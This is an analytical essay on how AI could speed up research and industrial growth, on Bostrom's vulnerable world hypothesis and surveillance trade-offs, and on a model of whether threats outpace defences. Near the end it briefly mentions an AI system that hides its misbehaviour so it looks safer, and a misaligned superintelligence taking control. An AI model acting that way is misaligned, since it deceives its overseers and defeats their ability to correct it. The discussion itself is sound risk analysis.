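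Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast a fully automated economy could grow. He assumes AI that can do humans' cognitive work at a competitive cost, but no other new technology. He uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to work out how much steel, electricity and machinery it takes to make more of everything, including robots. He finds that such an economy, using the production methods of 2017, could double its physical output about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. If it reinvested only half of its output, output would double every 20 months.

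The early years would be slower because the economy would start with few autonomous robots. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. An industrial explosion might therefore do little to relieve physical limits in the first few years after AI takes over research.

Binder also considers what would happen if one task in twenty always needed a human. He calculates that output could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because everyone whose job had been automated could move to the remaining tasks. This is Amdahl's law again, with an f of 5%. He expects that people would have worked out how to automate the last tasks by the time output had grown that much.

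Cotra and Lee differ mainly on whether robots will soon be good enough. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker could pay for itself in six weeks. Lee points out that a robot whose elbow motor wears out after one week would not be worth buying. He also doubts that existing robot hands come close to human ones. Even after someone builds a prototype humanoid robot that can do everything a person can, he expects it to take ten to twenty years to produce at least 100 million affordable, repairable ones. He cites the delivery-robot company Starship, whose robots seemed to work well when he visited. Six years later the company was much bigger, but its robots were still not everywhere.

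Cotra thinks robots are limited more by the AI that controls them than by their hardware. MacAskill and Moorhouse offer some support for this. They compare the dexterity of today's general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person, yet a surgical robot under human control can peel a quail's egg without damaging the membrane inside. If control is the main obstacle, progress in AI would remove it. Better control alone would not solve the durability problem that worries Lee, which is a matter of engineering and materials.

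Cotra and Lee have also forecast when AI will be "self-sufficient", meaning that AI systems and their machines could keep multiplying even if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his median is fifty. But physical research could speed up long before that. Lee agrees that AI could in theory direct human workers through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* also puts AI-directed human labour first, then machines that copy themselves, then atomically precise manufacturing.

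### How fast, according to whom

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in 2024 that AI would let biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years, a tenfold speed-up. If biologists kept doing the same experiments in the same order, this would require slow physical work to take up no more than a tenth of their time today, which seems unlikely for any research that involves animals or patients. The forecast is more plausible if AI greatly reduces the number of experiments each discovery needs.

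MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century of progress in a decade across technology as a whole. They allow for bottlenecks by requiring ten times as much research effort, but if 20% of the time needed in every field could not be shortened, progress could be at most five times as fast, however much effort was added. Their stronger argument is that average progress could speed up tenfold even if many fields did not speed up at all. If fields that account for half of all progress went twenty times as fast and the rest did not change, the average would still be 10.5 times today's pace.

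Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect much slower change. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* separates the invention of a method, such as large language models, from the development of products that use it and the spread of those products through society. A model can do well on tests long before anyone makes a useful product from it, and people then need time to adopt the product and adapt to it. These delays are a good reason to expect slow effects on the economy, but they are less reassuring about weapons, because a weapon can do harm even if only one person uses it.

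Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will help science much. In *Could AI slow science?*, they observe that the number of scientific papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress stayed constant or slowed. They conclude that producing papers is not the bottleneck, and that AI is likely to widen the gap between papers and progress unless institutions change. But we would see the same figures if ideas had become harder to find, as the estimates of β in the previous section suggest. In that case, more research effort would still bring more progress, but less than proportionally.

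Cotra's forecast is among the fastest. In an interview with 80,000 Hours in February 2026, she expected AI in the early 2030s to outperform the best human experts at everything a person can do remotely on a computer. She thought that within perhaps another year or two, AI might control enough machinery to handle every step of making more AI, from gathering raw materials to running chip factories. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the capabilities exist, because the industry is lightly regulated and already automates what it can. That argument would not apply to medicine, where regulators decide what reaches patients.

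She attributes the wide disagreement to the history each side starts from, though neither history includes an economy in which machines do the research. Those who expect slow change point out that the richest economies have grown at about 2% a year for more than a century, and that electricity, television and computers did not raise that rate. Those who expect fast change look back thousands of years, to when growth was perhaps 0.1% a year, and see it accelerating as larger populations found more ideas.

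Cotra has also claimed that a vast population of superhuman AI agents would probably develop molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light within a year or two. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) accepts that AI could improve very quickly once it automates its own research, but questions the assumption that a shortage of highly skilled workers is the main obstacle to such technologies. A nuclear weapon is much harder to develop than an axe, whoever does the work, and people who forecast nanotechnology after superintelligence rarely estimate how hard nanotechnology is to develop.

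Epoch AI, a research organisation, proposes making such estimates one technology at a time. Researchers would define the technology exactly, specify how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what machines they control, then estimate how long development would take. Similar engineering analysis has succeeded before. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. Epoch AI admits that it picked successful examples. Tsiolkovsky's calculation also showed only that spaceflight was possible and did not predict when it would happen.

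The reply leaves open whether Cotra is right. Epoch AI knew of only one public study that combined detailed engineering with explicit assumptions about AI, Binder's work on solar power. Until someone does a similar study of nanotechnology, "a year or two" is a guess about how much physical testing the work would need.

The table sorts fields by how much of their research time goes to slow physical work. Only the drug development figure comes from measured durations. The others are rough judgements about current research, and better experiments or simulations could move a field up the table.

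| Field | What still takes time | Share of slow physical work | Ceiling on speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and theoretical economics | Almost nothing | Under 10% | Above 10 times |
| Computational biology, where data exist | New measurements to check predictions | Under 10% | Above 10 times |
| AI software | Training runs and large experiments | 10-50% | 2 to 10 times |
| Chemistry and materials science | Making and testing samples | 10-50% | 2 to 10 times |
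| Laboratory biology | Growing cells and animals | 10-50%, more with long-lived animals | 2 to 10 times, or less |
| Drug development | Human trials | 55-69% | 1.4 to 1.8 times |
| High-energy physics | Building and running accelerators | Over 50% | Below 2 times |
| Atomically precise manufacturing | Building and testing each generation of tools | Unknown | Unknown |

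## The vulnerable world hypothesis

Faster research adds danger only if there are dangerous technologies left to discover. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has drawn many balls but no black one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. People cannot put a ball back in the urn, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

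*Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a 1945 speech by Bertrand Russell as a forerunner of the hypothesis, earlier than Drexler's or Joy's warnings. Russell gave the speech to the House of Lords after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

### Easy nukes

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, and only nine states have nuclear weapons today. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only a battery and a metal object between two sheets of glass.

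Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret. But he could hardly persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which would spread the secret. Even if he convinced President Roosevelt to close every university physics department, the dismissed physicists would wonder why, and some would work it out. Scientists in other countries would make the discovery themselves. The government could try confiscating glass and batteries, but both are very common.

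Bostrom describes two ways history might have gone if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. In the optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live without electricity, under constant surveillance, and the authorities may execute anyone who owns forbidden materials. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build a bomb. The real world avoided both by luck, because weapons-grade uranium and plutonium are hard to produce, which Szilard could not have known when he conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933.

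### What the hypothesis says

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely", unless it has moved far enough out of what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition.

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50% in world economic output that lasts over a decade. Today, 15% of the population is about 1.2 billion people. That share is more than twice the combined share killed by both world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic. Bostrom sets the threshold well short of extinction because he wants to know when a disaster would be bad enough to justify drastic political change, and people might accept such change to avoid disasters much less severe than extinction.

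The semi-anarchic default condition is the present world order, which has three relevant features:

- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing crimes, even crimes that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
- **Limited global governance.** There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when states think their vital security interests are at stake.
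- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states pursue money, power or status, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He does not say which technology the black ball would be, and he gives no date, so "at some point" could mean next year or a thousand years from now. The hypothesis also does not imply that civilisation is doomed, because people could change the political conditions first. It is therefore a claim about premise 2 of the argument for shrinking preparation time, that some results of research are dangerous. Any case for urgency has to rest on evidence about how fast people are making new discoveries.

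### Four kinds of vulnerability

"Easy nukes" is Bostrom's example of a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual would almost certainly devastate civilisation with it. The easier a technology is to use, the less destructive it has to be to qualify. If five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year, terrorists would become more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive, so Bostrom doubts that this would qualify. If the same five people could instead make a pathogen in that time that kills billions after a single release, he expects that civilisation would probably last only a few years. Both Al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons.

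In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors with ordinary motives gain by using a destructive technology. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after a surprise nuclear attack, largely because neither could find all of the other's missile submarines. Striking first was therefore pointless. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, only the side that struck first would have survived. Each government might then have attacked out of fear that the other was about to. New technology could also make aggression profitable, for instance by raising the value of land or minerals.

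Type-2b vulnerabilities arise when many people each do a small amount of harm and the total is devastating. In the "worse global warming" scenario, the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it really is, so the world warms by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C. Almost everyone has a reason to keep burning fuel, and their combined emissions devastate civilisation, though no single driver or factory owner could do so alone.

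A Type-0 vulnerability is a hidden danger in the technology itself. In 1942 Edward Teller, a Manhattan Project physicist, realised that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 proved them right. In 1954, however, American scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo bomb would release the energy of 6 million tonnes of TNT, or 8 million at most. It released 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute. Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in this calculation and not in the one about the atmosphere.

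An accident counts as Type-0 only if the people in charge would have gone ahead even without competitors. Suppose the calculations had shown a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere, and physicists had needed ten more years to settle the question. The Manhattan Project's leaders might still have tested the bomb for fear that Germany would get one first. Bostrom would class the resulting disaster as Type-2a, because rivalry caused it.

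His cleaner example is "surprising strangelets", in which a particle accelerator starts a reaction that converts the whole planet into an exotic form of matter. Physicists have calculated that the chance is negligible, but a hidden flaw in their analysis is much more likely than the accident. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) suggests that scientists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, would now meet far more resistance if they argued that an experiment was safe enough because its risk was no greater than that of natural extinction. It also warns that science would be paralysed if every improbable disaster were a reason to stop, so people should compare each one with other dangers that deserve attention.

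Engineered pathogens fit Type-1 best, since they spread by themselves and one release could be enough. They could also create a Type-2a vulnerability, for example if a government could secretly vaccinate its own population before attacking. The mousepox experiment described earlier, in which researchers made a virus far deadlier than they intended, was a small example of a Type-0 surprise.

Bostrom names atomically precise manufacturing (APM) only as a Type-2a vulnerability. A state that could build weapons very quickly might disarm its rivals before they could respond. APM would also fit Type-1 if people could buy a small machine that made weapons from common materials and nobody could restrict what it produced. Whether this is possible depends on the design of machines that do not exist yet, so the case for Type-1 is weaker than for pathogens.

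### How the number of actors changes the risk

A simple calculation shows how Type-1 risk grows. Suppose N people or groups are capable of causing a disaster, and each has an independent chance p of causing one in any given year. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is one in a million, the results are as follows.

| Capable actors | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years | Average wait for a disaster |
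|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 1,000 years |
| 10,000 | 1% | 9.5% | 100 years |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 63% | 10 years |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | Over 99.99% | 1 year |

The level of malice is the same in every row of the table. A technology that only a thousand specialists can use might cause no disaster for centuries, but it would probably cause one within a decade if 100,000 people could use it.

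Access matters as much as destructive power because expected deaths per year equal N × p × deaths per incident. Giving ten times as many people access therefore does as much harm, on average, as making each incident ten times as deadly. AI could raise N by helping people without specialist training, an effect researchers try to measure in experiments on biological uplift.

The number of incidents civilisation can withstand depends on how destructive each one is. If 100,000 people could each destroy one city, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year, the world would lose about one city every ten years. That would be horrifying but far below Bostrom's threshold for civilisational devastation. If everybody on Earth could do it, the same chance would mean about 8,000 attacks a year. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic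 residual.

The assumption that actors are independent fails in several ways. For example, they may all depend on the same method. Suppose a certain recipe for a weapon has a 10% chance of working, and that if it works, each actor has a one-in-100,000 chance a year of using it. The average chance per actor is still one in a million a year. But with 100,000 actors, the risk over ten years is now 10% rather than 63%, because there is a 90% chance that nobody can succeed. If the recipe does work, a disaster within the decade is almost certain, and there would probably be several.

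Actors also respond to one another. Bostrom expects that one spectacular attack would give other people the idea, which would raise p for everyone else. The attack would also make governments tighten controls, which would lower p. If the work takes a team of five, 100,000 capable people make up at most 20,000 teams, and any member might lose their nerve or talk to the police.

The people who gain access later may also differ from those who had it first. If the first thousand are scientists vetted by their employers and the next 99,000 are anyone with a laptop, p probably rises with N. It could also fall if the newcomers are much less skilled. Nobody has measured p for any technology of this kind, so the table only illustrates how quickly small individual risks add up.

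### What could stabilise a vulnerable world

Bostrom considers four ways to keep a vulnerability from leading to catastrophe:

1. Restrict technological development.
2. Change people's motives, so that there is no longer a large population with the usual range of them.
3. Establish extremely effective preventive policing.
4. Establish effective global governance.

Bostrom finds halting technological development unpromising as a general solution. Inventors nearly everywhere would have to stop work, and he counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. He does favour avoiding or delaying particularly dangerous lines of research, such as laser enrichment of uranium. A delay gives time for other measures, but it does not remove the danger if no good defence will ever exist.

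Bostrom estimates that changing people's motives enough to halve the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10%. Nobody knows how destructive a new technology would be, so the number of willing people it would take to devastate civilisation could be one, hundreds or many thousands. Halving the residual prevents the catastrophe only if the number required lies between the new total and the old one. If every order of magnitude is equally likely, the risk falls by 10% when the uncertainty covers three orders of magnitude and by 5% when it covers six.

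In the table above, by contrast, halving p nearly halves the yearly risk, because the table assumes that disaster has some chance of happening each year, while Bostrom asks whether enough willing people exist at all. The two approaches converge over a long period. With 100,000 actors, halving p lowers the risk over a century only from 99.995% to 99.3%, but it doubles the average wait for a disaster from ten years to twenty, which could matter a great deal to anyone building a defence.

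Motives are easier to influence while few people can use a technology. Bostrom notes that a new biological method might at first require expertise and a particular kind of laboratory, so screening the staff of such laboratories could lower the risk considerably for several years. Friendlier relations between even a few powerful states would help against Type-2a vulnerabilities, because the possibility of a safe first strike would be much less alarming between countries that trusted each other as Finland and Sweden do.

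More familiar precautions also leave gaps. Secrecy fails when somebody else makes the same discovery, and controls on materials fail when the materials are as common as glass. Punishment does not deter people who are willing to die. Bostrom concludes that a general ability to stabilise the world, whatever technologies are invented, would need far stronger versions of both preventive policing and global governance.

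To show what such policing might involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" (a deliberately Orwellian name) around the neck. The tag's cameras and microphones record continuously. AI checks the recordings for suspicious activity and passes anything worrying to human officers, who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that at $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of its economic output.

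Policing of this kind could stop individuals, but not governments that had reasons to attack one another. To restrain governments, Bostrom proposes a global body that could, for example, order all states to dismantle their nuclear weapons and then inspect those states as intrusively as necessary. A pathogen that could kill billions after one release would require both the policing and the global body, because any country that didn't monitor its citizens would put all the others at risk.

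Bostrom also doubts that the world could wait until a danger became obvious. The United States and the Soviet Union understood the risk of nuclear war, and the nuclear powers together spent more than ten trillion dollars on their weapons, yet decades of negotiation brought only limited disarmament. If somebody published an easy way to cause mass destruction, governments might have only days or hours to respond. He therefore suggests that states could build a surveillance system in advance and keep it on standby. He acknowledges that this would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism", which someone could switch on for other purposes.

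In the meantime, Bostrom suggests partial measures, such as background checks for staff in certain biological laboratories and having DNA synthesized by a few closely monitored providers instead of on machines that anyone can buy. These would protect against only some black balls.

### Abuse of surveillance and world government

The most obvious objection is that global surveillance and world government could be as bad as the dangers they are meant to prevent. A despotic government could use constant surveillance to make rebellion impossible. A world government captured by a harmful ideology might never let anyone try an alternative. Bostrom describes both dangers in the paper, and in a 2023 interview with UnHerd he gave "some kind of global totalitarian surveillance dystopia that you could never overthrow" as an example of an existential risk.

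He even suggests how such a regime could cause devastation by his own definition. Rulers today have practical reasons not to kill much of their population, because it would provoke revolts and wreck the economy. AI police and robot workers could remove those restraints, although he thinks rulers with this technology would often have less reason to kill as well. *Democratising Risk* uses the term "response risk" for the possibility that measures against existential risk do more harm than good, and argues that scholars in this field run a high risk of recommending measures that do.

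In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković adds that surveillance could enlarge the group it is meant to catch. He thinks totalitarianism radicalises a significant part of the apocalyptic residual, so creeping surveillance could produce more people who want to destroy civilisation, which would seem to justify still more surveillance. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade the Earth after Red Guards kill her father.

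A novel is not evidence of how often surveillance causes more attempts, and the increase would have to be large to cancel out the benefit. Surveillance that stopped nine out of ten attempts would do net harm only if it increased the number of attempts more than tenfold. But systems that stopped only half would do net harm if they more than doubled the number, and systems built in a hurry may well perform that poorly.

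Bostrom replies that a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a more dangerous one begun in a panic. He adds that a surveillance system could require several independent bodies to approve any use of it, and could show officials only the information they needed. His argument also applies only to acts that nearly everyone condemns, not to ordinary crime or dissent. He declines to say whether stronger surveillance and global governance would be desirable overall, and says that the hypothesis is one reason in their favour, which people have to weigh against other reasons.

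Some of Bostrom's defenders think critics overlook these conditions. A reader commenting on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the same forum, points out that his paper calls continuous surveillance necessary in the specific case of a pathogen that could kill billions after one malicious use. Ćirković likewise thinks that Hobson and Corry (2023) misunderstand Bostrom in *Existential security*, since his measures would become more oppressive only in proportion to the threat.

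Bostrom's point about timing weakens this defence. If the system has to exist before anyone knows what the threat is, people will have to accept some danger of abuse without knowing whether there is a threat to justify it. Only the intensity of use would be proportionate to the threat, and the standby version already gives governments the means to use the system as they like.

### Protective inventions

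In the simplest version of the urn, each ball has a fixed colour, but how dangerous a real technology is depends on what else exists. A pathogen that could kill billions today might be a minor threat to a population with effective masks, clean indoor air and vaccines that factories can produce within weeks. If protective inventions are common enough, drawing more balls could make the world safer.

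Bostrom says vulnerabilities can close. In his "easy nukes" scenario, this would happen once people could affordably prevent explosions from doing unacceptable damage. He also recommends work on disease monitoring and air filters. But he doubts that every danger has a good defence, and nuclear explosions may be one that does not. In that case, the world stays vulnerable permanently unless it changes politically.

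Even after somebody invents a defence, the vulnerability stays open until people have made and distributed it. Researchers use growth models of risk to examine whether faster progress closes vulnerabilities sooner than it opens new ones.

### Whether an urn describes invention

In Bostrom's urn metaphor, people learn a ball's colour only after drawing it, whereas inventors usually know a good deal about what they are trying to make. Bostrom concedes this and suggests imagining balls whose texture gives some clue to their colour, with elastic bands that tie certain balls together so that drawing one brings out others. He also suggests replacing the single careful hand with a crowd of prospectors all grabbing at once.

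Ćirković thinks these amendments do not go far enough. He proposes that researchers map the connections between technologies, including unbuilt ones that known physics allows. They could then find the black balls in advance and leave them in the urn. He compares this to a good mechanic's mental map of how a car's thousands of parts work together, which the car's owner lacks when the engine fails. He argues that the connections should be traceable because engineers always build on existing methods through many steps of testing and improvement.

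The proposal resembles Epoch AI's suggestion that researchers estimate how hard each technology would be to develop. Ćirković answers those who think the task is impossible by listing experts who wrongly said the same of other things. Orville Wright, for example, said no aeroplane would fly from New York to Paris. Ćirković admits that the list does not prove that anyone can make the map.

Castle Bravo is a reason for caution, because some of the world's best-informed physicists misjudged a bomb they had designed. Bostrom also warns that risk assessment can increase risk, since a detailed map of dangerous technologies would help anyone looking for them. A rough map would still help governments decide which defences to start on first.

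In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is moving the world towards something like easy nukes, and he worries about relying too much on governance. The historical record is inconclusive. Nobody has drawn a black ball in thousands of years, which suggests that such balls are rare, but the hypothesis requires only one, and most of the inventions in that record were made before people could edit a genome or split an atom.

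## Why faster research can leave less time to prepare

A dangerous invention does much less harm if people already have a defence against it. Faster research brings forward both the invention and the defence, so it doesn't necessarily leave less time to prepare. A small model with invented numbers helps illustrate when it does.

Suppose a threat is R years of research away at today's pace. The defence needs C years of research, then F years of work that AI does not speed up, such as building factories or persuading parliaments to ratify a treaty. People start on both today. If research runs s times as fast as now, the threat arrives after R/s years and the defence is ready after C/s + F years. Slack is the number of years between the defence being ready and the threat arriving:

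slack = (R − C)/s − F

If slack is negative, the threat comes first, and people have no defence for that many years.

### An easy defence and a hard one

Suppose a distant threat is 30 years of research away at today's pace (R = 30), and an easy defence needs 10 years of research (C = 10) plus 5 years of work that faster research doesn't shorten (F = 5). At today's pace, the defence is ready in year 15, fifteen years before the threat arrives. If research runs ten times as fast, the threat arrives in year 3. Research on the defence then takes one year, but the remaining work still takes five, so the defence is ready in year 6, three years too late. Slack reaches zero at a fourfold speed-up, when the defence is ready just as the threat arrives.

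If the two research times are swapped, the threat takes less research than the defence. At today's pace, the threat then arrives in year 10 and the defence in year 35, which leaves people exposed for 25 years. If research runs ten times as fast, the threat arrives in year 1 and the defence in year 8, so the exposed period shrinks to seven years.

| Research speed | Slack with an easy defence (R = 30, C = 10) | Slack with a hard defence (R = 10, C = 30) |
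|---|---|---|
| Today's pace | 15 years | −25 years |
| 2 times | 5 years | −15 years |
| 4 times | 0 | −10 years |
| 10 times | −3 years | −7 years |
| 100 times | −4.8 years | −5.2 years |

Faster research hurts preparation when the threat needs more research than the defence, and helps when the defence needs more. It can therefore hurt even when the defence would already have been late. If the threat needs 12 years of research at today's pace, and the defence needs 10 years of research plus 5 years of other work that faster research doesn't shorten, the defence arrives three years after the threat. If research becomes ten times faster, the threat arrives after 1.2 years and the defence after 6, so the defence is 4.8 years late.

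At very high speeds, R and C hardly matter. Both columns approach −5 years because the research finishes almost at once, leaving only the wait for factories or ratifications. This makes the model easier to use, since nobody can estimate with much confidence how many years of research an unbuilt weapon still needs, but there are records of how long factories and ratifications have taken.

The hard-defence column also makes acceleration look slightly better than it is. The exposed period is shorter, but it begins in year 1 instead of year 10, so people lose nine years without the threat. Working out whether total risk over the whole period rises or falls requires a separate calculation.

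The model also assumes that people start work on the defence today. Often they start only once the threat has appeared, and are then exposed to it for C/s + F years. For the easy defence, that is fifteen years at today's pace and six with a tenfold speed-up, so faster research always helps a society that never prepares in advance. Losing preparation time, such as the fifteen years of slack, therefore matters only if governments would have used that time to prepare.

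### When threat and defence speed up by different amounts

AI need not speed up research on threats and defences equally. If it makes research on the threat a times as fast and research on the defence b times as fast, then:

slack = R/a − C/b − F

With the easy defence, if AI speeds up the threat tenfold and the defence only twofold, slack is −7 years instead of −3. Even if AI finished the defence research instantly, slack would still be −2 years, because the threat arrives after three years and the slow work takes five. If a is larger than R/F, which is 6 here, no amount of research on the defence can close the gap. With the hard defence, speeding up the defence alone sixfold would eliminate the 25 years of exposure.

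The attacker may also have to do slow work. A country that knows how to design a nuclear bomb still has to enrich uranium or make plutonium. If this work takes the attacker G years, F − G replaces F in the formula, and if G is larger than F, the defender stays ahead however fast research becomes. For a self-spreading virus and the vaccine against it, G is small and F is large.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) gives one example in which defences could improve faster than dangerous capabilities and one in which they could improve more slowly. Forecasting might be easier to automate than the skills that help people make weapons of mass destruction. Governments would then have better predictions of how and when an attack might come by the time AI had those skills. AI safety research, however, might be harder to speed up than capabilities research because safety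 is harder to measure. For example, a system that hides its misbehaviour can look as if it is getting safer. The same difficulty probably affects other defences. A government may not find out whether its emergency plan works until there is an emergency, whereas a weapons developer can test a weapon before using it.

### How long governments have taken

For many dangers, F includes agreeing on rules. The table gives the dates for four well-known cases.

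| Danger | Starting point | Agreement | Rules take effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Discovery of fission, December 1938 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, July 1968 | March 1970 | 31 years |
| Recombinant DNA | First recombinant molecules, 1972 | Asilomar meeting, February 1975 | US guidelines, June 1976 | About 4 years |
| Biological weapons | British proposal for a treaty, 1968 | Biological Weapons Convention, April 1972 | March 1975 | About 7 years |
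| Damage to the ozone layer | Paper on chlorofluorocarbons, June 1974 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | January 1989 | 14.5 years |

These totals include years when nobody was trying to reach an agreement and years when scientists were still collecting evidence, so they are not estimates of F. A fairer estimate starts from the first concrete attempt at the rules that eventually took effect.

In 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control, but it could not reach agreement with the Soviet Union. In 1958, Ireland proposed at the United Nations that countries act to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect a little over eleven years later, by which time five countries had tested a nuclear bomb.

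Recombinant DNA is genetic material that researchers make by joining pieces from different organisms. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues published a letter asking scientists to postpone certain experiments with it until somebody had assessed the dangers. Scientists met at Asilomar in California seven months later and agreed on principles for containing the work. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in June 1976, just under two years after the letter.

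The Biological Weapons Convention took nearly seven years from the British proposal, though that starting point is somewhat arbitrary because the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned the use of biological weapons in war. The Montreal Protocol also took about seven years, counting from the start of talks on a treaty to protect the ozone layer in 1982. Eight years before those talks, the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland had warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy ozone.

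So the estimates of F are roughly two, seven, seven and eleven years. In the example of the distant threat with an easy defence, research on the defence would, at today's pace, finish twenty years before the threat arrived. With an F of two years, the defence would still arrive just in time at a tenfold speed-up. With an F of seven, slack would reach zero at a speed-up of just under three times, and with an F of eleven, at less than two. With the three longer estimates, the defence would therefore arrive too late even if progress sped up by far less than a century in a decade.

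Part of each delay came after governments had agreed. The three treaties took between fifteen and thirty-five months to take effect after opening for signature, and most of that time was spent waiting for countries to ratify them. If research moved at ten times today's pace, thirty-five months would be enough for about 29 years' worth of research at the current rate.

Four cases are a small sample, and all of them ended in agreement. Failed efforts have no completion date, so leaving them out makes F look shorter than it is. Between 1995 and 2001, for example, diplomats negotiated a protocol for checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft, and the convention still has no inspection system. On the other hand, the governments in these cases were not working as fast as they could. Governments might move much faster if they expected a catastrophe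 within three years.

### Why some rules came quickly

The recombinant DNA guidelines came quickly because few laboratories could do the experiments, and their scientists wanted to get back to work. The National Institutes of Health also paid for much of the research, so it could make compliance a condition of its grants without waiting for Congress to pass a law. This approach helped prevent accidents by scientists who were willing to cooperate.

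A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could develop substitutes to sell instead. It also helped that British scientists reported in May 1985 that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning severely every spring. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol 28 months later. They began with a partial cut in production and tightened it at later meetings, much the kind of correctable decision Collingridge recommended. Phasing out production took longer than reaching the agreement. Rich countries did not finish until 1996, and poorer ones had until 2010.

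The Biological Weapons Convention was easier to agree because President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, and because governments left out inspections, which might have made the treaty an effective defence. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly enlarged its weapons programme. The seven years it took were therefore only long enough to get a promise. Getting reliable protection takes longer, and nobody knows how much longer.

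### The pacing problem

The legal scholar Gary Marchant described the pacing problem, the tendency of law to lag behind technology, in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011). He argued that technology was developing ever faster while law was, if anything, slowing down because of gridlocked legislatures, rigid regulations and slow courts. As a result, some problems fall under outdated rules and others under no meaningful rules.

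Some of the delay is useful. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1* describes an "information problem" in which regulators who act at the first sign of an innovation may waste their effort on something that soon fades, or write rules that are too strict or too weak. But gathering information is a kind of research, so it belongs in C and AI could speed it up. Analysts with good AI tools might work out in months what took the ozone scientists years, at least where the measurements already exist. Legislative gridlock belongs in F, and better analysis doesn't necessarily shorten it.

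One response is to rely less on legislation. In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem in AI*, Marchant favours soft law: standards, codes of conduct and guidelines that set expectations but are not directly enforceable as law. He concedes that soft law is far from perfect and defends it mainly because he thinks the alternatives are worse. The recombinant DNA guidelines came close to soft law because they bound only researchers the agency funded. Soft law can shorten F considerably when everyone whose compliance matters is willing to follow it, but the people Bostrom worries about most are not.

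*Measuring AI R&D Automation* says faster progress could also spur governments to reform, but warns that it could push them into hasty restrictions that are too broad or impossible to enforce. The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole is an encouraging case in which alarming news led to quick action, but it came while there was still time to act. The first misuse of one of Bostrom's black balls might come too late for that.

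### Leaving the work to later AI

One objection is that if AI is going to be so capable, people could wait and let it do the preparing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts this objection in terms of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. On this view, the only thing worth working on now is alignment, which means making AI pursue the goals its makers intend. If superintelligence is badly misaligned, it will take control and no other preparation will matter. If it is aligned, people can use it to solve the remaining problems.

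MacAskill and Moorhouse think the reply is right about some work. For instance, if AI is about to transform the search for new drugs, searching by hand today helps patients only in the years before that happens. The slack model leads to the same conclusion, but only for research.

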